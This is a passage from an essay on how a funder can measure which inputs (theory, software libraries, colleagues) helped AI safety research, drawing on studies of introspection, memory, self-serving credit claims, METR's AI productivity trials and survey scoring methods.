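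The delay also makes survey results harder for a funder to act on. A survey of papers from 2026 might show that theory from 2012 to 2019 was valuable, but the funder can now pay only for new theory, which may take just as long to influence an experiment. If recent theory gets little credit, it could be useless, or it could be too early to tell. A new software library that nobody has used after three years is much easier to judge.

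## Whether people know and remember what helped them

Surveys and case histories both rely on people to say what helped them. An author filling in a questionnaire, or an engineer explaining where a missile part came from, may never have noticed an influence or may have forgotten it. Psychologists can study these errors by supplying the influence themselves and comparing its actual effect with what people report.

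### Hints that people don't notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords with an extension cord. Most could not find a fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he wandered around the room. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

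When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

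People probably credited the useless hint because it looked like the solution, which also involved a weight on a cord. The researcher in the invented paper about models that agree with users who are wrong could make a similar mistake. If she had read a famous article on flattery shortly before her colleague's remark at lunch, she might credit the article because its subject matches her result. A few people in Maier's experiment may have been right to deny that they were helped, since they might have thought of the pendulum at that moment anyway, but most people needed help and under a third acknowledged getting it.

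Nisbett and Wilson used this and many other experiments to argue that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's. When asked what influenced them, people name causes that would plausibly have had that effect, rather than recalling the mental process itself. If this is right, people will be accurate when the true cause is also the obvious one, and an outsider who knows only the basic facts will be just as accurate.

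Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. They had women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected their ratings. The experimenters measured each factor's actual effect by comparing ratings made with and without it. Other people guessed the effects without seeing the file. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

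| Quality rated | Agreement between readers' reports and actual effects | Agreement between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. For the other qualities, their reports were almost useless as a guide to the actual effects but still matched the outsiders' guesses. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the figures are imprecise. The experiment suggests checking a survey of research inputs by asking people who have never seen the papers to predict how authors will divide the credit. If they can, the authors' answers may reflect common beliefs about research more than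 anything the authors observed.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is relevant to whether a survey should name the inputs. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

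When the experimenters asked directly whether the words had affected their answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. Depending on the answer, the number of students who reported an influence was between 0% and 244% of the estimated number influenced. Asking directly therefore led more students to report an influence, but their reports didn't match the answers the words had affected. This is a reason to be cautious about Open Philanthropy's high rank when respondents saw its name on a list, although it doesn't show that the rank was wrong.

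People also credited things that had made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students reported about the same emotional impact with or without the description, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They add that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence them. A survey's organisers may know no better than its respondents which inputs mattered.

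In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) questioned how much these experiments prove, pointing out that the experimenters had information the participants lacked. A participant who read one version of a file couldn't see a difference that appeared only when the two groups were compared. This is a fair defence of the participants, but an author who has done a project only once also has no other version to compare it with.

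In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) criticised an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. According to Newell and Shanks, people may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they looked at. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and they could have been correct about what they were thinking when they chose. But a funder often wants to know about such indirect causes. If a library makes one analysis much easier than another, a researcher may truthfully say that she chose the easier one because it looked promising, without mentioning the library.

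Other critics argue that accuracy depends on when and how someone asks. Ericsson and Simon (*Verbal Reports as Data*, 1980) accept reports of what people are attending to, especially if they think aloud while working, but distrust explanations put together afterwards. Petitmengin and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) repeated an experiment in which people choose between photographs and then receive the one they rejected. In the original, people failed to notice about 80% of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had rejected. In the repeat, people noticed 80% of the swaps when a trained interviewer helped them describe how they had chosen. People may therefore know more than their first answer suggests, but the interviewer asked about a choice made moments earlier, while a survey of researchers might ask about a project that began eighteen months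 ago.

People can also mistake someone else's idea for their own. In *Cryptomnesia* (1989), Brown and Murphy had groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, then asked each person to recall their own contributions and think of new ones. Depending on the task, roughly 3–9% of answers repeated something another person had said, even though participants had been told to avoid this. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), Stark, Perfect and Newstead had people suggest new uses for everyday objects. A week later, people were especially likely to claim others' suggestions as their own if they had spent time improving them.

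These experiments used trivial ideas, so the 3–9% figure is not a reliable estimate for alignment research. But researchers spend much of their time improving other people's ideas, which is the activity that led to the most errors. The researcher who wrote the invented paper worked on the forum post's prediction for months and could come to think of it as her own. She is less likely to make this mistake about the library, because her code loads it by name. She will probably credit her colleague for a suggestion that resembles the eventual result, but she may not realize that a passing remark helped her if it only turned her attention in the right direction, just as Maier's subjects did not realize that the moving cord had helped them.

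### How much time a tool saved

It is easier to know that a tool helped than to know how much it helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs about AI tools with their working times. The study came from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

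The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who believed in the 20% saving would think it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, but the trial's estimate is 100 minutes.

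The developers logged their own working times, and most recorded their screens, so they seem to have known how long tasks took. They could also predict fairly well which tasks would be long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the version of the task that they had not done. Authors would have to make the same kind of judgment to say what would have replaced an input.

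The developers' estimate of 20% is also suspiciously close to their forecast of 24%. If they had consulted their experience, their estimate should have moved much further from the forecast. Outside experts who knew the trial's design made the same sort of error, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this pattern if the developers were reporting a general belief about AI instead of what had happened to them.

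Becker and colleagues also labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, though the trial couldn't establish whether they traded speed for ease. Researchers might give too much credit to a software library that removes the most tedious part of a project for the same reason.

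People don't always overestimate what a tool did for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which developers did a short standard task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but estimated a gain of about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right. Either way, a funder can't correct for overestimation by dividing all reported time savings by the same number.

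*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found positive effects more consistently in developers' perceptions than in objective measures. Part of the difference may come from how the questions are worded. If a questionnaire asks people whether they agree that a tool made them faster, those it slowed down and those who noticed no change can only disagree. The reviewers also point out that perceived gains and measured performance may reflect different things, so a gap between them doesn't always mean that developers misjudged.

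The slowdown itself is out of date. The developers in the trial used AI tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and AI has improved greatly since. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

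METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, and one person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Experiments on any popular research tool could have the same problem. The more researchers value a tool, the harder it is to find anyone willing to work without it, and the more a funder has to rely on researchers' opinions of it.

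Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR asked in one version how long last month's work would have taken without AI, in another how many copies of the respondent without AI could replace them, and in a third what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third versions should have given nearly equivalent answers, but they did not.

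The time a tool saves can overstate its value, because people may use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone might use AI to make an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand, but that they would never have made without AI. Similarly, an author who says that a library saved her three weeks may be counting analyses that the paper did not need.

The survey also gives some reason to suspect exaggeration. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. The medians may not represent technical workers in general, because most respondents came from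 GitHub, academic directories and the staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoided asking people to imagine working without AI. Participants all spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training program, and each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method compares an input with a realistic substitute, and it could also compare two versions of a software library. It works less well for a theoretical post, because participants can't forget what they have already read about the topic.

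The trials give little reason to doubt the claim by the invented paper's author that the library helped, because she can describe what it did. Her estimate of three weeks deserves much less trust, even if she has often written similar code, because the developers in METR's trial knew their projects very well and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Her guess about doing without the forum post deserves even less trust.

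### Forgotten inputs and wrong dates

Memory adds further errors. Nisbett and Wilson's participants usually explained themselves within seconds or minutes, when they still knew which words or objects they had seen. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, because people would forget the real influence or fill the gap with a plausible one. An author asked about a two-year-old project may therefore describe how research usually goes instead of how that project went.

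People also forget that they ever held a different opinion. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson describe, researchers recorded high-school students' views on busing pupils to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed with each other discussed the issue with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original views, and told them the answers would be checked, they remembered, on average, having opposed busing from the start. None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their position. Students in a comparison group recalled their earlier views accurately.

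The forum post in the invented paper could lose credit this way without the author forgetting that she read it. If it persuaded her that models trained on approval would learn to please people, she may now believe she had always thought so, and remember the post as a good statement of her own view. Theory is more likely than software to lose credit this way, because it works by changing what people believe.

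People also misdate events. Remembering an event as more recent than it was is called telescoping. *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews* (Neter and Waksberg, 1964) measured it by asking households about home repairs. In some interviews, the interviewer first went over the jobs the household had reported last time, so that the household wouldn't report them again. In others, the interviewer only asked about the past month. Without the reminder, households reported roughly 40% more jobs, and the excess in spending was even larger. They had apparently counted older jobs, especially expensive ones, as part of the past month.

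Forgetting had the opposite effect. When the interviewers asked about several months instead of one, households left out many small jobs but few large ones. A question about a fixed period can therefore give large items too much weight, because people add large items from before the period and omit small ones from within it.

The length of the period also affects how much telescoping distorts the answers. Suppose a researcher starts using one new tool every month and remembers each one as two months more recent than it was. She would name three tools instead of one if asked about the past month, and 14 instead of 12 if asked about the past year. A longer period reduces the relative error from telescoping, but gives her more time to forget minor tools.

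People sometimes remember events as more recent than they were, which is called telescoping. A researcher asked about the past year may therefore mention an old theoretical post that impressed her when she read it sixteen months ago. Her answer would be wrong about the date but would give the funder a better idea of what her paper depended on. A funder who wants to know about a particular paper has little reason to limit the question to the past year.

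Dates that authors supply from memory need the same caution. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, authors rated references as more influential when they said they had found them before the project began. A paper found early has more time to shape the work. But an author who can't remember when she found an influential paper may assume that it came early, because influential papers usually do.

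*Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (Brewer, 2000) reviewed studies that asked respondents to name their contacts from memory and compared the answers with fuller lists. Respondents regularly left out a substantial share. In one study, students in a university residence left out about a fifth of the friends they later picked out from a list of residents. They seldom forgot their best friends but missed about a quarter of the more distant ones.

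This would distort a survey of research inputs, though perhaps not by much. Suppose two close colleagues and eight acquaintances helped equally with a project. If the author remembers both colleagues but forgets a quarter of the acquaintances, she will name eight people, and the colleagues' share of mentions will rise from 20% to 25%. The distortion would be larger if people are more likely to forget someone who once answered a technical question than a friend down the corridor, which seems likely.

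The researcher will probably remember a library that she used every week, and her code would show it even if she forgot. She is more likely to forget the post, because she read it early on and because it may have changed her mind so completely that she no longer remembers thinking otherwise. She is least likely to forget her office neighbour's help, but she may give no credit to a stranger who made an equally useful comment online.

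### Whether nearby colleagues get too much credit

Nearby colleagues might deserve the extra credit they get. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) used the large survey about references to examine whether scientists are more influenced by work from their own institution. It compared how the same author rated two references, one from the author's institution and one from elsewhere. Authors rated the influence of work from their own institution 0.68 points higher on the five-point scale, nearly five times the difference associated with a tenfold increase in citations. They also rated their knowledge of that work 0.92 points higher.

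The survey also asked authors how they had found each reference, and they could tick more than one answer. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated a reference's influence when they ticked each answer, controlling for the other answers.

| How the author found the reference | Share of references | Difference in influence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knew its author personally | 14% | +0.35 |
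| Conference, presentation or class | 5% | +0.32 |
| Recommended by a colleague | 10% | +0.28 |
| Listed in another paper | 25% | +0.14 |
| Database search | 64% | +0.04 |
| Not sure | 4% | −0.18 |

Duede and colleagues conclude that meeting people at seminars and on committees exposes scientists to ideas that they would not otherwise find. In support, they report that the effect of sharing an institution is strongest when the two papers are about different things. If *s* measures how similar the titles and abstracts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, their main model implies that sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher influence rating by

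$$e^{\,2.156-1.131s}.$$

This gives 2.8 for papers with the same content and about 8.6 for completely unrelated papers, which is the figure that Duede and colleagues highlight. Most references are quite similar to the papers that cite them, so the usual effect is well below 8.6. Where someone works is also a weak predictor of any single rating. In a simpler version of the model, it accounts for only 1.5% of the variation between the two references that an author rated.

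All of this depends on authors' own judgments of influence, as Duede and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that choosing the references at random reduces the problem, because authors could not pick their favourite stories about chance meetings. The design also removes the sort of forgetting that Brewer reviewed, since authors saw both references on the screen. But an author could still rate a paper higher because it brings a familiar face to mind. Each author also rated influence and knowledge in one sitting. If she knows a neighbour's paper well, she may find it easier to think of ways it affected her.

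Papers from an author's own department scored lower than papers from other departments at the same institution. If familiarity alone explained the result, they should have scored highest, because people usually see their departmental colleagues most often. The lower scores are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, and they fit Duede and colleagues' view that departmental colleagues know too much of the same material to surprise each other.

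Self-citations might also explain the result, since authors tend to rate their own papers generously. The survey offered "self-citation" as an answer to how authors found a reference, but Duede and colleagues don't mention removing those references. However, a scientist's earlier papers usually come from the same department and cover similar topics. Self-citations should therefore have made the result strongest for the same department and for similar papers, but the opposite was true in both cases.

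One version of the objection, based on Nisbett and Wilson's theory, survives these checks. Many scientists believe that unexpected conversations with people in other fields lead to new ideas. An author who sees an unrelated paper by someone from across the campus may rate it as influential because it fits this belief. That would produce the pattern in the data, where work that was close by, unrelated and from another department received high ratings. Comparing the ratings cannot rule this out, because the belief and a real effect would produce the same ratings.

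The choice of references could also contribute, because Duede and colleagues studied only work that authors had cited. Scientists may hear about many of their neighbours' unrelated papers and cite only the few that helped, while citing strangers' papers for routine background. The neighbours' papers would then have a high average rating even if most of the work done nearby had no influence.

Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or ratings suggests that at least part of the effect is real. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studied laboratories on a Paris campus that had to move because of asbestos removal. The available space largely determined which laboratories ended up together. Those that came to share a location were about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, and their topics and references grew more alike. However, collaboration isn't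 the same as influence, and the study looked at laboratories rather than individuals.

It seems reasonable to conclude that being nearby does increase influence, and that this accounts for an unknown part of the 0.68 points. As a rough test, a funder could subtract the full 0.68 from the average rating of nearby inputs. If inputs from people at the author's own institution average 4 on the same scale and outside inputs average 3, the nearby ones are still ahead after the subtraction. If the gap is only half a point, the tendency to credit people nearby could explain all of it.

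This test works only for cited papers that authors rate from a list. The invented paper's author gave 30 of her 100 points to a suggestion made in conversation over lunch, but nobody asked about the other conversations she had that month. The suggestion probably deserves some of those points, because she can say that it stopped her looking in the wrong place. Closeness could also have raised the library's score if its maintainer works down the corridor. The forum post was written by a stranger several years ago, so its 10 points are more likely to be too low.

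## Respondents who rate their own papers, tools and employers

A respondent who works near the maintainer of a software library has a reason to remember it. She may also share an employer and a funder with the maintainer, which would give her a stake in how the library scores. Many respondents in a small field have such a stake, because the people who know a tool best often wrote part of it, work for the organisation that maintains it or depend on the same grants.

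*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The true number may be higher, since the author said in a comment that they had missed some organisations. Suppose that 30 of the 600 use a specialised library enough to judge it, and that 10 of those 30 have written code for it or share its funder. A survey of 125 randomly chosen researchers would reach about six people who could judge the library, and about two of them would have a stake in it.

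A stake can also lower a rating, for instance if the respondent maintains a competing library. The stake need not be financial. Loyalty or politeness may have affected how respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey rated their own employers or Open Philanthropy itself.

### Choosing between one's own paper and a famous one

In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen compared scientists' opinions of their own papers with their opinions of other people's. They emailed 19,546 researchers at three American universities, and 1,819 took part. Each respondent saw up to ten pairs of papers and chose the paper in each pair that had influenced their own research more. Some of the papers were the respondent's own, and others came from the ten most-cited papers that the respondent had ever cited.

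When respondents compared their own paper with a famous one, they preferred their own 61% of the time, although it had more citations in only about 0.5% of these pairs. Respondents would produce the same 61% if they automatically chose their own paper in 22% of the comparisons and split evenly in the rest (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61).

Respondents at Indiana University also saw papers drawn at random from everything the invited researchers had written or cited. They preferred their own paper to a random one 97% of the time, and a famous paper to a random one 98% of the time. They were evidently reading the titles, and they readily acknowledged the influence of famous papers when the alternative wasn't their own work.

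Radicchi and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that researchers base most of their work on their own earlier results. If the researcher who wrote the invented paper had already published a method for finding patterns of activations, she might use it in every project, and it really would have influenced her more than a famous paper on language models. She would also know her earlier paper better and could be more certain of what it had contributed.

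The study's appendix gives this explanation some support. When respondents compared two of their own papers, they preferred the newer one 56% of the time, even though newer papers usually had fewer citations. When they compared two famous papers by other people, they preferred the newer one 51% of the time, which could be chance. A general habit of favouring recent work should have affected both kinds of pair. Scientists' current projects often continue their last one, so their latest paper may well matter most to them, but they may also simply be fondest of it.

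To separate influence from bias, a survey needs ratings from someone who worked on the same project but has no stake in the paper being rated, such as a co-author. Suppose Dana and Eli write a paper that draws on an earlier paper by Dana alone. Dana rates the earlier paper's influence at 5 out of 5, and Eli rates it at 3. Dana's rating may be higher partly because she knows what she took from the earlier paper. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, people also gave lower ratings to references that a co-author had added. To estimate this effect, the organisers could ask both Dana and Eli about a stranger's paper that Dana added to the reference list. If Dana rates it at 4 and Eli rates it at 3, her knowledge of the references she added accounts for one point of the original gap, and her stake may account for the other.

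One pair of authors would prove nothing, but an average over 50 such pairs would be informative. The average would still be imperfect, because Dana probably knows her own paper better than a stranger's.

Self-interest biases a comparison less when the respondent has the same stake in both items. Radicchi and colleagues found that respondents comparing two of their own papers chose the more-cited one 61% of the time, and nearly 75% of the time when the papers differed by at least 50 citations. They conclude that authors are good at judging their own papers against each other, but concede that knowing the citation counts may influence authors' choices. A funder could reasonably ask someone who maintains two libraries which matters more, but ignore that person's opinion on whether either matters more than someone else's dataset.

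### Claims that add up to more than 100%

Another way to detect bias is to ask people for their shares of joint work, since accurate shares can't add up to more than 100%. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much of various household activities each spouse was responsible for. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports that each couple's answers added up to 103% on average. Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, so they weren't only trying to look good. They had been present for everything they did themselves but only some of what their partner did.

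*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) reports much larger totals, based on 46,910 claims that applicants for Canadian scholarships and fellowships made about their share of the work on their publications. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%, a total of 128%. On papers with three authors, the total was 155%.

The applicants had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but these totals don't prove that they did, because the first and second authors were mostly describing different papers. A student who is second author of a two-author paper may have shared the work unusually equally, so 49% could be accurate. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre had no estimates from the applicants' coauthors for the same papers.

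*Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) examines how researchers judge their own and their co-authors' contributions, and reports that most have a biased view of their own, wherever their name appears in the author list. Herschlag (2020) replied in *The individual and the team in collaborative science* that contributions need not add up to 100%, because two laboratories can both be indispensable to a study, just as a model and a dataset can.

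Herschlag also points out that people tend to value the kind of work they do, since otherwise they would do something else. Someone who maintains a software library may have built it because they already thought software was important, in which case they would rate software highly even without a stake in it. A sample full of engineers would therefore favour software even if none of them had written any of the tools on the list.

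The experiment in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023) avoids the problem of totals. Groups of three people solved a riddle in an online chat, and each member then divided 100% of the credit among all three. Participants earned more the closer their shares came to the judgments of outsiders who had read the chat. They still gave themselves 51% on average, and the outsiders gave them 33%. The outsiders couldn't see ideas that a participant never typed, but that can't explain the 51% average, because accurate shares for three people must average a third.

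The experimenters also tested whether participants overestimated their scores on a science quiz. Those who did were no more likely to claim too much credit for the riddle. A funder therefore can't expect to identify biased raters with a general test of overconfidence.

People may sincerely overestimate their contribution or exaggerate it on purpose. *Borrowed Plumes* (Kinnl, Möller and Walter, 2023) separated the two by having pairs of strangers take turns moving tiles in a sliding puzzle. Each move brought the puzzle closer to its solution or further from it, so the experimenters could calculate each player's true share. If one player made five good moves and one bad one, and the other made four good and two bad, their net contributions were 4 and 2, and the first player's share was 67%.

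Participants overestimated their share even when paid for accuracy. They claimed more when a larger claim earned them a larger bonus, though they held back somewhat if the bonus came at their partner's expense. Men and women overestimated equally, but men exaggerated more when doing so earned them money. A survey can therefore collect inflated answers even when respondents have no reason to exaggerate.

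### Considering everyone else's work first

If people overclaim because they think mainly about their own work, reminding them of other people's work should make them overclaim less. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, tested this on 197 authors of articles in management and psychology journals. One group stated what percentage of the work they had done. The other group wrote down their co-authors' initials, considered each person's contribution, and gave a percentage for everyone, including themselves.

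To compare articles with different numbers of authors, the researchers multiplied each person's claim by the number of authors, so a claim of 30% on a four-author article became 120%. On this measure, considering the other authors reduced the average from 140% to 123%. After adjusting for the number of authors and the respondent's place in the author list, the reduction was about 4.5 percentage points of the work.

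Schroeder describes the 140% as the sum of what the co-authors claimed, but Caruso and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of overclaiming. First and second authors, who had probably done more of the work, were more likely to answer, so even honest claims would have averaged more than 100%. The difference between the two groups is more reliable evidence than either figure alone.

Schroeder reports an experiment in which business students claimed less credit for their study group's work even when they had only listed the other members' names, without giving them any percentages. This suggests that the reminder does more than make people notice that their numbers should add up to 100.

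The correction can also go too far. In another of Caruso and colleagues' experiments, groups of four wrote an essay together, so accurate shares would have averaged 25%. Members who judged only themselves claimed 25.6% on average, and those who first considered each of the others claimed 21%. Everyone had watched the essay being written sentence by sentence, so there was little overclaiming to correct.

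Among the journal authors who had considered their co-authors' contributions, those who claimed more of the work were less interested in collaborating with the group again (a correlation of −0.40). This relationship was weak and could have been chance among those who had judged only themselves. Thinking about each co-author may have reminded the hardest workers how little some of the others had done. However, authors who considered the others were also happier with the order of names on the article.

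In an AI safety survey, the equivalent would be to ask a maintainer to consider every other input to a paper before rating their own tool. This might remind them of inputs they had overlooked, but it would not reduce their interest in a high score. It could even backfire if several maintainers were competing for one grant, because a maintainer who expects rivals to inflate their ratings has a reason to do the same. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, warn that people who consider competitors' perspectives may expect selfishness from them and become more selfish themselves.

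### Disclosing ties and hiding names

Organisers can ask respondents to disclose their ties to each input. Factual questions, such as whether they have contributed code or received money from the same grant, should work better than a question about whether they can be impartial. Lab Manager's *Researchers overestimate their own honesty* reports a survey in which 44% of researchers thought they followed good research practice better than most others, and only 1% thought they followed it less well.

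Disclosure lets the organisers compare the results with and without the people who have ties, but it doesn't correct the ratings themselves. It takes little more than a few extra questions. In a field of about 600 people, though, the answers can also identify a respondent. For example, there may be only one university researcher who both maintains a certain library and receives money from a certain foundation.

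Anonymity protects people who want to criticise a funder or a colleague's tool, but respondents can still gain by praising their own. If the funder supports whichever library gets the highest average rating, a maintainer benefits from rating their own library highly, even anonymously. Players in the sliding-puzzle experiment exaggerated when they stood to gain, even though they were strangers and never saw each other's claims.

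Anonymity may make exaggeration worse. Lepper and colleagues found less overclaiming when group members knew that the others would see their claims, especially if they had discussed the credit beforehand. Colleagues can challenge an inflated claim, but they can also pressure the rater to be polite, so publishing raters' names with their ratings would probably discourage honest criticism. As a compromise, an organisation with no stake in the results could collect raters' names and their ties to what they rated, and give the funder only averages. With six informed raters, though, even an average may not conceal who gave a tool its lowest score.

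### Leaving out ratings from people with a stake

A stricter remedy is to drop each respondent's ratings of inputs in which they have a stake, and keep their other ratings. Let *r*<sub>ij</sub> be respondent *i*'s rating of input *j*, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the respondent has a stake in that input and 0 if not. The input's score is then

$$R_j=\frac{\sum_i(1-s_{ij})\,r_{ij}}{\sum_i(1-s_{ij})}.$$

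The numerator is the sum of the ratings from people without a stake, and the denominator is the number of those people. In the invented example below, five researchers rate three inputs from 0 to 10, and an asterisk marks a rating by someone with a stake.

| Respondent | Library | Dataset | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, who maintains the library | 10* | 6 | 3 |
| Elif, who works for Dev | 9* | 5 | 4 |
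| Femi, who built the dataset | 5 | 8* | 5 |
| Grace, who wrote the post | 4 | 7 | 9* |
| Hugo, who has no ties | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all ratings | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Average without asterisks | 4.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The library falls from first place to a distant second, just ahead of the post. It loses the most because two of its five raters had a stake in it. Organisations with many employees in the sample would likewise lose the most ratings.

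The rule only removes people who may be too generous, so ratings from rivals who may be too harsh still count. If all three inputs are competing for one grant, Femi and Grace have a reason to rate the library low. Removing rivals as well would leave only Hugo, and his answers would decide the ranking.

Excluding only the ratings in which a respondent has a stake keeps much more data than excluding every respondent who has one. Suppose a survey of 125 people covers 20 inputs, and each respondent has a 5% chance of having a stake in each input, independently of the others. The chance that a respondent has no stake in any input is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave about 45 respondents, while excluding only the affected ratings would leave about 119 ratings of each input.

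For a specialised tool, even this rule can do more harm than good. Suppose that *n* people rate the tool, *m* of them have a stake, and the stake raises their ratings by *b* points on average. If ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and people with a stake are as well informed as everyone else, dropping them reduces the average squared error of the score only if

$$b>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{m(n-m)}}.$$

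If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and one of ten raters has a stake in the tool, dropping that person's rating makes the average more accurate only if it is inflated by more than about 2.1 points. Below that, the inflation shifts the average so little that losing the rating's information does more harm. If six of the ten have a stake, the threshold falls to about 1.3 points. A funder would rarely know the size of the inflation, but could check whether dropping these ratings changes which tool comes first. If it doesn't, the funder needn't decide which average to trust.

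The formula favours exclusion too much if the people with a stake know more than the other respondents. Dev may be the only respondent who knows that a recent repair to the library saved several projects, or that most users could easily switch to a competitor. The organisers could drop Dev's rating and still ask for facts that others can check, such as which papers relied on the repair.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than people predict

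The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring method that is meant to reward honest answers, so that a survey doesn't have to exclude anyone. Drazen Prelec proposed it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) for questions whose true answers nobody can check. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. They earn a higher score if their own answer is more common than people predicted.

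Let *x̄*<sub>j</sub> be the share of respondents who choose answer *j*, *y*<sub>j</sub> one respondent's prediction of that share, and *ȳ*<sub>j</sub> the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the *n*th root of their product). In the simplest version, a respondent who chooses answer *k* gets

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than respondents predicted, and the second penalises inaccurate predictions. Suppose 20 researchers say whether their last paper depended on a certain library. Eight (40%) say yes, although everyone had predicted 25%.

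| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 | 0.42 |
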